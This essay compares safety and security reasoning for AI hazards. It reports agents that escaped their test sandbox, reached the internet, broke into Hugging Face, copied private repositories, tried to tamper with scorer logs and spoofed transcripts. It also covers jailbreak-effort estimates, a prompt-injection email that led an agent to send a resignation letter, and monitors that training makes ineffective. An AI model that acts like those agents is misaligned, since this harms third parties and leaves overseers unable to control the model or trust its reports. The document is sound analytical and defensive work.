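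4. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows the time an attacker must spend to get any given number of answers.

An *uplift model* then converts hours into risk. It compares the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant to the expected harm if nobody had released it. For each situation,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success.

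A novice's chance of success depends on how long he persists. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards add time but do not change what a novice asks. If getting *r* answers from an unprotected assistant takes *w* weeks, and evading the safeguards to get the same answers takes another *e* weeks, then a novice has the same chance after *w* + *e* weeks with the safeguarded assistant as after *w* weeks with the unprotected one.

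The figures in the next table are invented. Ten novices make an attempt each year, and the safeguards double the time everything takes. A novice who spends five weeks with an unprotected assistant achieves nothing.

| Weeks before the novice gives up | Share of novices | Chance of success without an assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
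| 20 | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 40 | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The unprotected assistant would add 0.64 successes a year, and the safeguarded one adds 0.08. If the developer has set the limit at 0.1, it can release the assistant only with its safeguards.

The margin disappears if somebody publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on practically any request. Evasion then takes almost no time, and the added risk rises back towards 0.64. Clymer and colleagues plan for this as in assumed breach. The developer keeps the red team working after release, lets it buy jailbreaks on the black market, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is approaching the limit. In one simulation, which also uses example figures, a month was soon enough, because novices need time to exploit a universal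 jailbreak and the risk took three months to cross the limit after one appeared.

That reasoning fails for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, and the researchers do not resolve such cases. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Deliberately pessimistic estimates would help, but the researchers warn that too much pessimism will cause false alarms.

The structure of the argument is more useful than its numbers because it shows where the argument still depends on claims of completeness. One premise, based on expert assessment, is that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular path to harm. If a second path exists, or if the assistant is a serious help to trained professionals, measurements of the first path do not cover that risk. Another premise is that the set of harmful requests represents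 what novices would ask. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to show when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing the requests that should be easiest to get past the safeguards, because a red team that fails with those would probably fail with the rest.

The red team, by contrast, can use any method its members think of, rather than working from a list of jailbreaks. The developer claims only that less skilled people will need at least as many hours as the team did.

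### Thousands of hours, and six

Anthropic published the best-known estimate of how much attack effort a real safeguard withstood. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, in this case Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a bug bounty, outsiders tried to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of these attempts, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

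With no successes in 4,720 hours, the rule for clean tests gives an upper limit of about one success per 1,600 hours. The limit applies to people like the participants, working as they did. The estimate relies on self-reported hours, which the researchers say may make it too high, and many of those hours may have come from people with little chance of succeeding.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how testers of a later version avoided one such inflation. They counted the red team's queries without those from users whom the classifiers refused 5 per cent of the time or less, because such users were probably not attacking anything. A jailbreak counted as successful if its answers earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answers. A method that reliably earned 45 per cent would therefore count as a failure, although its answers might still be useful to somebody.

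Davies (2025), who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time its experts needed to get past a model's safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. This is the roughly 40-fold difference in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The team has still broken every system it has tested. Davies also reports that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. More capable models were hardly more resistant, so he credits the gains to developers who invested in safeguards.

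The latest figures are similar. In 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming how well the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards, and no independent figure exists for the released version.

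Six hours and 4,720 hours are consistent because different people were attacking different systems, but a number of hours means little unless the claim also specifies whose hours they are. A single expert's six hours are also a small obstacle in the uplift model. Someone who plans to spend 20 weeks on an attack, and who could do what the institute's experts did, would lose about one working day, since a universal jailbreak takes no further work once found. The safeguard therefore has to rely mainly on novices being less skilled, providers banning accounts, and developers fixing the jailbreaks they discover. If a developer finds and closes each jailbreak within a day, even an expert has to spend another six hours the next day.

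Measuring attacks in expert hours also leaves out automation. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes a team at the UK AI Security Institute sending thousands of automated questions to a system that had at first refused, until it complied. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A claim stated in hours of human work therefore needs a second limit, on queries or money, to cover an attacker who leaves a program running overnight.

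OpenAI's main public figure for its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is a refusal rate on the company's own tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the model refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. This rate does not measure how much effort an attack needs, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's system card for the model describes two other kinds of test. One replays jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and the other uses automated attackers to search for new ones. Only the second could support a claim about effort.

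### One narrow jailbreak

Most of these bounds concern universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* distinguishes from narrower methods. This focus is reasonable because a person attempting something complicated needs many answers. But it leaves out narrow jailbreaks, and in June 2026 one of these led to two models being taken off the market.

On 12 June the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes the company's statement that the evidence concerned a possible narrow jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and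 fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same and that defenders do it every day. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its description shows that an attacker's dangerous request can use the same words as a legitimate request from the code's owner.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had by then trained a filter to block such requests, but the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The Miami Herald lists further commitments, including early government access to future models and a new bounty programme for Fable 5.

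Reports of jailbreaks can overstate what an attack achieved. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, describes a claimed bypass of Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Any count of successful attacks depends on who grades the outputs, and a company is not an ideal judge of its own safeguards.

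### Instructions planted by third parties

Prompt injection resembles the attack in which a customer typed a database command into the shop's web form. Programmers call that attack SQL injection, after the usual database language, and they can reliably prevent it with a *parameterised query*. This sends the shop's command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains, and programmers don't need a list of malicious addresses.

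David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. A model receives its developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in white letters that tells the model to approve him. Nothing inside the model marks that sentence as data. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to favour the recruiter's instructions or by labelling the outside text, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He warns buyers to distrust products that claim to "stop" it, and advises against filters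 that block known phrases because attackers can reword them endlessly.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, reaches much the same conclusion about Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams that target people. The company therefore tries to find attacks faster than outsiders can. It trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and let it test each attack on a simulated agent whose private reasoning it could read. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation.

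OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against such attacks and uses the attacks to improve the monitoring around it. The company can see the agent's reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders, and an adaptive attacker is a much better test than a fixed list. But the post does not give the attacks' success rates before and after these changes, and OpenAI concedes that guarantees are hard to give. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to check what it is about to do before they confirm a purchase or an email. Following this advice limits the damage if an attack works, as the principle of assumed breach requires.

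### Limiting what an agent can do

David C treats a model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning that outsiders can trick it into misusing its privileges. He concludes that designers should put most of their effort into restricting the model's actions with ordinary software. He cites a rule that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, which came from a conversation between Willison and another programmer. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

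CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a more detailed design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts. Suppose the shop's owner tells her agent, "Send the supplier the invoice she asks for in her latest email."

1. A planning model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the invoice number and the reply address, fetch that invoice, send it to that address.
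2. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the number and the address. It cannot use any tools, and it cannot send instructions to the planning model.
3. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter applies a policy to the action and to the labels on the values involved, and either allows or blocks it.

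If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the customer records, the program will not delete them, because it has no deletion step and the email cannot add one. An attacker might instead alter the data so that the quarantined model returns his address in place of the supplier's. Separating the two models would not prevent this, but the labels can, because a policy may allow the invoice to go only to someone entitled to read it, which the attacker is not.

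The argument covers any text that anybody puts in the email, so it does not require a list of attacks. The 1972 reference monitor was similarly meant to cover any program a user wrote. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because in most of the scenarios the agent settles its plan before it reads any of the attacker's words, so their attacks were bound to fail there.

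The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that the policies forbid what the owner would want forbidden, and somebody has to check both assumptions. A single permission to send email would be too broad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected prompt could use it to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The paper also criticises CaMeL's programming language, a restricted form of Python, because features inherited from Python make plans difficult to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal notation for the order in which things may happen. None of these measures ensures that an email's contents are true, so an attacker can still distort a summary the owner asks for, and she may act on it.

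The main drawback is lost flexibility. Nasr and colleagues write that designs of this type suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how useful an agent is. For example, OpenAI advises its customers against asking an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. The planning model cannot write a program for that request without knowing what the emails say, and reading them would remove the protection. The rule about dropping privileges has the same drawback, and The Record reports that the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Some tasks can therefore be done only by an agent without a guarantee. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

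### Users who are not attacking anything

A person who asks a chatbot about medicines usually wants a correct answer. If the answer is wrong, the user did not go looking for the error, and it will occur about as often next month as this month unless the model or its users change. The safety pattern works under these conditions, and the developer can measure how often each kind of harmful answer occurs in a sample of ordinary conversations.

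Static tests are useful here if the sample resembles real use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one medical conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous error, the developer must test about 300,000 conversations and find none. If users hold a million such conversations a week, there could still be up to ten dangerous errors a week on average. The developer could then decide whether to tolerate that or add a warning. Red-team hours don't estimate this rate, because they measure how hard it is to cause a failure on purpose.

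The list of hazards can still be incomplete because some harms do not appear in any single request. A user might ask about sleeping tablets, then about wills, then about who will look after a dog, and each question would be harmless alone. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor in severe cases where the risk comes from context rather than an explicit request, and that it applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. These are the company's own comparisons, but they concern the relevant kind of hazard. After an incident, safety engineers would add the new case to a hazard log, and distressed users, unlike attackers, will not deliberately avoid the cases already in it.

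An ordinary user who is convinced that he has a particular illness may rephrase his question until the model agrees. If the model wrongly agrees 3 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent, he has a 46 per cent chance of getting that answer within 20 attempts. He isn't trying to defeat a safeguard, but testing each question only once would considerably understate his risk. This behaviour is common enough to observe in real conversations, so developers can include it in their tests.

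Defences against attackers also affect legitimate users, for example when a filter blocks harmless programming tasks. OpenAI limits this problem by making Astra more cautious only for accounts it judges to be high-risk, which works as long as it judges them correctly. A refusal can also be dangerous, for example if a nurse asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid giving one. When a developer tightens a filter after a jailbreak, it should record the extra refusals in the hazard log.

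## AI hazards that come from the model's own optimisation

Some harmful behaviour involves only the model, unlike jailbreaks, planted instructions and misunderstandings, which all involve somebody else. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an agent working on a task tries one approach after another until something succeeds. Both are searches that can find rare weaknesses, much as Eve did with the checksum.

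### A search with nobody behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, argues that ill will is not the important part. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security expert named Coral describes a program that receives one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, and it receives a billion inputs a second. If the inputs are unrelated to the flaw, each has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of triggering it. A program that had run since the universe began would have received only about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs, so it would almost certainly never have misbehaved. But an opponent who understands the program might find a bad input in an afternoon.

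Coral tells her listener, who has concluded that the difficulty lies in facing a clever enemy, that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." The rare states become likely because something selects for them, and either a burglar or a training process can do this.

Soares makes the same comparison in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), a talk at Google. An attacker may break into a system by chaining together a dozen flaws, none of them serious in ordinary use. AI systems also search very large spaces of possibilities, and the highest-scoring option is often an extreme case that the designers never pictured. Soares therefore wants systems to be "robust to intelligent searches for loopholes". He does not assume that an AI system will act as an enemy. He thinks alignment research should prevent that, because trying to outwit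 an arbitrarily intelligent opponent is "a losing game".

The notes that MIRI published with the talk describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who wanted a circuit that oscillates, meaning that it produces a steadily repeating signal. They left the design to a genetic algorithm, which works like this:

1. Generate a set of circuits.
2. Test each one and score it by how well its output oscillates.
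3. Keep the best, make slightly altered copies of them, and go back to step 2.

Engineers would normally set the rhythm with the chip's capacitor, a component that stores charge, but the winning circuit did not use it. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picked up an oscillating signal from the test device, and played it back. Bird and Layzell had assumed that any circuit with an oscillating output must be generating it, and their score did not distinguish a generated signal from a relayed one. Presumably some early circuit picked up a faint trace of the signal by chance, scored a little better than its neighbours, and passed the trait on to its copies. The algorithm had no representation of Bird, Layzell or radio. Soares notes that it might have behaved as intended in a computer simulation, because the trick depended on hardware that a simulation would have left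 out.

The number of candidate designs tested matters more than how common the loophole is. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole in the scoring, and any design that does so outscores every design that doesn't. The designers test some number of candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

| Candidates tested | Chance that the winner exploits the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
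| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The winner among the 100,000 candidates almost certainly cheats, even though an inspector who picked one at random would almost certainly pick an honest one. The arithmetic is the same as for an attacker who decides how many times to try, except that here the developer increases the number of tries by paying for more training, usually in the hope of a better model.

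In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky points out that a designer who expects a criterion to produce a particular result is implicitly claiming that every other possible result would score lower. This is a demanding completeness claim. A bridge designer has to find only one design that stands up, whereas Bird and Layzell needed every possible circuit that scored well to generate its own signal.

Yudkowsky's more extreme example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that acts to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay noticed that such an agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. Its search would then exploit the scoring process as well as the task. Yudkowsky says this behaviour would follow from the agent's definition and would not be a malfunction.

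Living things respond to selection in similarly unplanned ways. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay on an online forum, cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly, and in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. Wade's criterion did not distinguish between these ways of having few adults.

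### Whether training is like an opponent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, thinks the comparison with computer security is misleading. Attackers study a security product that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, and soon it blocks almost none. Pope argues that a training technique that produces a well-behaved model 99 per cent of the time would not fail in this way, because the training algorithm does not study the technique and change itself to defeat it. He thinks such a technique would be close to a full solution.

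Pope is right about the algorithm, but a weaker kind of adaptation can happen within one training run. Suppose a monitor catches 99 out of every 100 times a model cheats, and the developer feeds its verdicts back into training. In each round, the kinds of cheating it catches score lower and become half as common, while the kinds it misses score higher and become twice as common. After five rounds, about 35 cheats remain of the original 100, and the monitor catches 3 of them. Training has cut cheating by almost two-thirds but has also made the monitor nearly useless, although nothing in the process was trying to evade it. These figures are invented, and the effect depends on the feedback, so Pope's argument holds if the developer uses the monitor only to measure cheating.

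Pope also argues that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or add together weight changes from separate training runs, and the model often still works. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol will usually produce nonsense or a security hole. This is a good reason to distrust loose analogies between the two fields, but the tolerance is mostly for changes that nobody chose in order to cause harm. The checksum also coped well with noise, but not with deliberate tampering. Programs that play Go better than any human have lost to simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play, so a system can withstand accidental damage and still be vulnerable to a search for its weaknesses.

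A third objection is that alignment researchers often disagree about what a result means, whereas in computer security it is usually obvious whether somebody has broken a system. Pope gives the example of a prediction that self-reinforcing patterns might hijack a training process. One researcher constructed a small, artificial case where this happened. About two and a half years later, another made the case slightly more realistic by raising the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000. The results were very different, and weakly suggested that the problem shrinks as models grow. The two sides interpreted these results differently.

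Others who share Pope's doubts add that failures attract more attention than successes. This is a fair criticism of collections such as *Specification gaming examples in AI*, whose compiler asks readers to submit interesting examples that are missing. The list leaves out training runs that went as planned, so it shows that models game their objectives but not how often, and the safety pattern needs that rate. For the security pattern, a single real example is enough to refute a claim that the gap does not exist. But a developer still has to decide how much to spend on closing gaps, and a collection of striking cases is a poor basis for that decision.

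The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Pope accepts that a seriously misaligned model would be an intelligent adversary and would call for security thinking. He denies only that this possibility makes ordinary training adversarial. His critics accept that the training algorithm is not trying to trick anyone, but reply that it searches for a model that does well on the chosen objective and data, so developers need to ask before training what sort of model that would be. Yudkowsky, too, writes that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right.

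Optimists and critics disagree about what share of the objectives and datasets that developers might plausibly choose would produce a model with acceptable aims. Pope thinks a fairly large share would, partly because models learn from a vast amount of human writing and have become better at inferring what limited instructions mean. Other optimists add that extreme actions usually serve only a few possible goals, so a model that is unsure of its goal would tend to avoid them. The critics think only a small share would. Nobody has measured it, and comparisons with locks, rockets or evolution are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

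### Telling three kinds of failure apart

Since both sides would treat a misaligned model as an opponent, it matters whether a given failure came from one. When a model does something harmful that nobody requested, there are three broad explanations:

- **Random fault.** The model makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong file because it misread a name. The mistake does not help it to score or to finish its task.
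- **Blind search.** Training or repeated attempts find a gap because using it pays. Nothing in the process represents the people who check the work, as with the circuit that became a radio.
- **Evasion.** The model represents its overseers, including what they look at and what they would object to, and acts so as to get around them.

Several kinds of evidence help to distinguish them.

| What investigators can examine | Random fault | Blind search | Evasion |
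|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what benefits from the failure | Nothing in particular | The score or the task | The score, the task or some other aim of the model |
| Effect of more training or more attempts | No regular pattern | Failures that pay become more common | Failures that pay may become harder to see |
| Effect of closing one gap | That failure stops | Another gap may take its place | Another gap may take its place, probably where nobody is looking |
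| Effect of changing only whether the model expects a review | None | None | Failures move to the work that it expects nobody to review |
| The model's written reasoning and records | No mention of the gap | Discussion of the task or score | Discussion of reviewers, or false records meant for them |

The row on expected review describes an experiment in which a developer gives a model 1,000 tasks with signs that somebody will check the work, and the same 1,000 tasks with signs that nobody will. If the model cheats 30 times in the first set and 28 in the second, its cheating probably doesn't depend on whether it expects review. If it cheats 5 times in the first and 40 in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This would not prove that the model planned to deceive, because a reminder that someone will check may simply prompt more careful work. A model that recognised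 the experiment might also behave well in both sets, which would make the result falsely reassuring.

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes cheating in evaluations run by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR found that models were aware that their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. This goes beyond blind search, since the models represented what people wanted. But a model can know that an action is unwelcome without hiding it, and one that cheats openly is easier to supervise than one that hides its cheating.

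Models in everyday use behave similarly. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes models that use access keys they should not use, delete files or cross security boundaries when a task is hard. It warns that such behaviour is more common in its writer's work than for most users, because he sets models very difficult tasks with little supervision. Commenters on the essay at the forum LessWrong dispute whether current models go further. One holds that models do not strategically cover up mistakes and will generally admit them when asked, while another disputes part of this, citing the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview.

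### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in an isolated environment and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events, which began two months earlier.

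| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training receives a task that depends on files it cannot reach. It tries to get to the internet and fails. |
| 12–13 May | An agent that needs a missing file leaves a note asking other agents for it. Others find such notes and add their own, which creates a message board. |
| 26 May | By this date agents have reached the internet. Around the same time an OpenAI team sees some of this activity. |
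| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and block the flaws they know about. |
| 8–9 July | Tests have resumed. Agents create a new message board and reach the internet again through a flaw that nobody had known about. |
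| 10–13 July | Agents use credentials they found online to get into Hugging Face. They run code on 41 of its production server workers and copy four private code repositories. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it with the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |

A random fault cannot explain this, because the same kind of behaviour recurred for two months in several separate runs and nearly always served a task that an agent was trying to finish. The impossible task that OpenAI accidentally set on 8 May resembles the circuit experiment. The agent could not finish the task in the intended way, so it kept trying other things, and a flaw was among the things it could reach.

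In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes out that it had found. Its list of flaws was accurate but incomplete, and within three days agents searching for a way out had found another route. A break-in team had done the same to a repaired system in the 1970s.

The message board also made a break-in more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-in takes three steps and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of completing each step. An agent working alone then has a one in a million chance of breaking in, and if 1,200 isolated agents each try once, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.12 per cent. If the agents can share what they find, the group needs only one success at each step, which is almost certain with 1,200 agents. OpenAI's agents shared credentials in this way. An analysis that treated each agent as a separate small risk would have badly underestimated the danger.

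Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood contractor's summary, reports that within four hours agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. Yet they then spent days on a joint effort to get the scorer to accept cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack. It says METR's reconstruction of the motive was that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked.

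In the early accounts, by contrast, the agents were after answers. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not even have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may have been right about the agent's attitude to Hugging Face, but agents that try to alter logs so that a cheat will pass must have some representation of the difference between a cheat and an acceptable answer.

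Readers who discussed the METR report on LessWrong suggested why the agents did not stop once they could produce answers. Under ExploitGym's instructions, an agent fails if it gets the answer by any route other than the intended flaw, and the public version of the scoring software checks for this. The agents may have wrongly assumed that OpenAI's version did too. One reader, citing the report, said the intended flaw could not be exploited at all in 30 to 40 per cent of tasks. If this explanation is correct, the agents kept searching for a way around the rule against cheating because it stood between the answers they already had and a score. Hay had predicted something similar for AIXI.

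The incident therefore falls between blind search and evasion. The agents modelled an overseer, but that overseer was mostly software. According to a heading in METR's report that one reader quoted, agents "only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". One exception was an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it in harmless terms.

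An agent that falsifies its logs to fool a scorer can also mislead the people overseeing it, even if it never meant to, because both may read the same logs. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, meaning that they did not truthfully record what the agent had done. The agent's motive still matters for predicting its behaviour, because an agent that wants to satisfy a scorer may have no reason to resist a person who intervenes.

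The evidence also supports some of what the optimists expect, since the models had evidently learned some human norms. One agent worked out that another had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity, and decided to stay out of it. Another agent vetoed a plan to deceive people, although it had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded a malicious dataset. But the refusals did not prevent the break-in, because a break-in needs only some of the agents to go ahead.

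The incident is weak evidence about how often a released product would behave this way, because ExploitGym asks models to hack and OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards. The investigation was also narrow. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the investigators could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although GPT-5.6 Sol had played a minor part in the incident and GPT-5.6's analyses sometimes excused the agents' actions. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

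The evidence also does not show where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reports that the research agents that built the July message board were trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Training may therefore have rewarded them for using both, but the timing alone does not establish that. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators, ideally independent, to ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR counts dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat.

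CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The clearest was the alert of 27 June, because staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the run continue.

### How far the comparison with attackers holds

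The defenders of Exchange Online could not read the intruders' plans, repeat the intrusion with one detail changed, or alter what the intruders wanted. A developer can do all three with a model, at least to some extent. METR could reconstruct a motive because the agents had written out their reasoning. A developer can copy a model, run the copy a thousand times with and without a message board, and compare the results. It can also remove impossible tasks from a test, or retrain the model with a better objective. Human attackers choose what to probe, but a developer largely controls what a model can learn about its defences, because it can keep some checks out of training so that the search gets no feedback from them.

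These advantages shrink as the amount of activity to analyse grows. According to one reader of the report, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse one week of activity. At that scale, investigators depend on other models, which may share the faults of the models they examine. Reading a model's reasoning is also less informative if training has taught the model to leave out whatever monitors object to, as in the example of the monitor that caught 99 cheats and later 3.

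It is also hard to say what the "attacker" can do. A developer can limit a model's time and access, but has to estimate its skill from tests that may be out of date by the next model. In July OpenAI relied on its agents being unable to reach the internet, which was true only if the internal software they could reach had no unknown flaws. A bounded claim that rests on such an assumption is useless. The forum essay that cites Wade's insects makes a more general point. Developers train a model on assumptions about what it will and will not learn, and a more capable learner is more likely to discover that one of them is false. The essay's hypothetical example is a programming model that writes code with flaws its reviewers cannot detect. By rewarding the code, the reviewers reinforce the habit of writing such flaws. One commenter correctly objects that false assumptions also cause disasters in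 nuclear reactors, but reactors do not learn, so they do not get better at finding the false assumption.

Yudkowsky recommends removing such assumptions instead of defending them. His example is a file of passwords. One programmer hides the file in a protected part of the disk and hopes that nobody manages to read it. Another stores only a *hash* of each password, a value from which nobody can feasibly work out the password, so the system remains secure even if somebody reads the file. He would have an AI system that might improve quickly stop whenever it improves by more than a set amount and wait for a person to approve the change, so that nobody has to guess how fast it will improve. He would also let it use only methods that an operator has approved, since a list of forbidden methods will always miss some dangerous ones.

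OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July mostly forbade known routes. Approving only certain routes would have been stricter, but it might not have been enough, because the agents got out through a service they were allowed to use and needed for installing software. Cutting them off from every shared service would have made some tests impossible or less realistic. Designers of shared computers had the same difficulty with covert channels.

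Yudkowsky goes further and argues that nobody should run a search that would cause harm if it succeeded. Developers can apply this when they write objectives. A test is this kind of search if it rewards an agent for reaching an answer and relies on barriers to block every improper way of reaching it. But a company that wants to know whether its models can break into computers has to let them try, so his advice conflicts with the purpose of hacking tests.

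Retraining cannot undo harm that has already happened. Hugging Face can replace stolen credentials, but it cannot recall the copies of its four private repositories. OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the agents had finished, which would have been far too late if the agents had done something worse. Soares compares an advanced AI system to a space probe, whose engineers can correct its software after launch only if the antenna, the receiver and the updating code all work. Similarly, developers can retrain a model only while they still control the model and the means of correcting it.

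## Choosing the analysis for a given AI hazard

A developer usually has to choose its tests and safeguards before it knows whether harm will come from a user, a fault or a search. Specialists disagree about how to choose. Some sort hazards by the direction in which harm flows, and others by whether anybody intends it. A third group would apply established safety practice to all hazards.

### Which way the harm flows

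Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, chooses between safety and security methods by the direction of harm. Safety engineers protect a system's surroundings from the system, while security engineers protect the system from its surroundings. Most worries about AI concern what it does to people, so Khlaaf thinks safety methods suit them better than threat modelling. In her view, analysts can still use threat modelling within a safety assessment by treating a threat as one kind of hazard. If someone might tamper with a medical model's training data, for example, the analysts would model that threat as part of assessing the danger to patients.

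She thinks AI developers have borrowed carelessly from several fields. Security scoring systems such as DREAD give subjective results and rate single vulnerabilities, when the weakness may lie in the whole design. Methods from hardware safety assume that parts fail at random at measurable rates, but software fails because of its design. She also objects to treating alignment as a form of safety, because a system that does exactly what its makers want can still hurt people. For example, makers may require a self-driving car to get into the correct lane before a turn, while a separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

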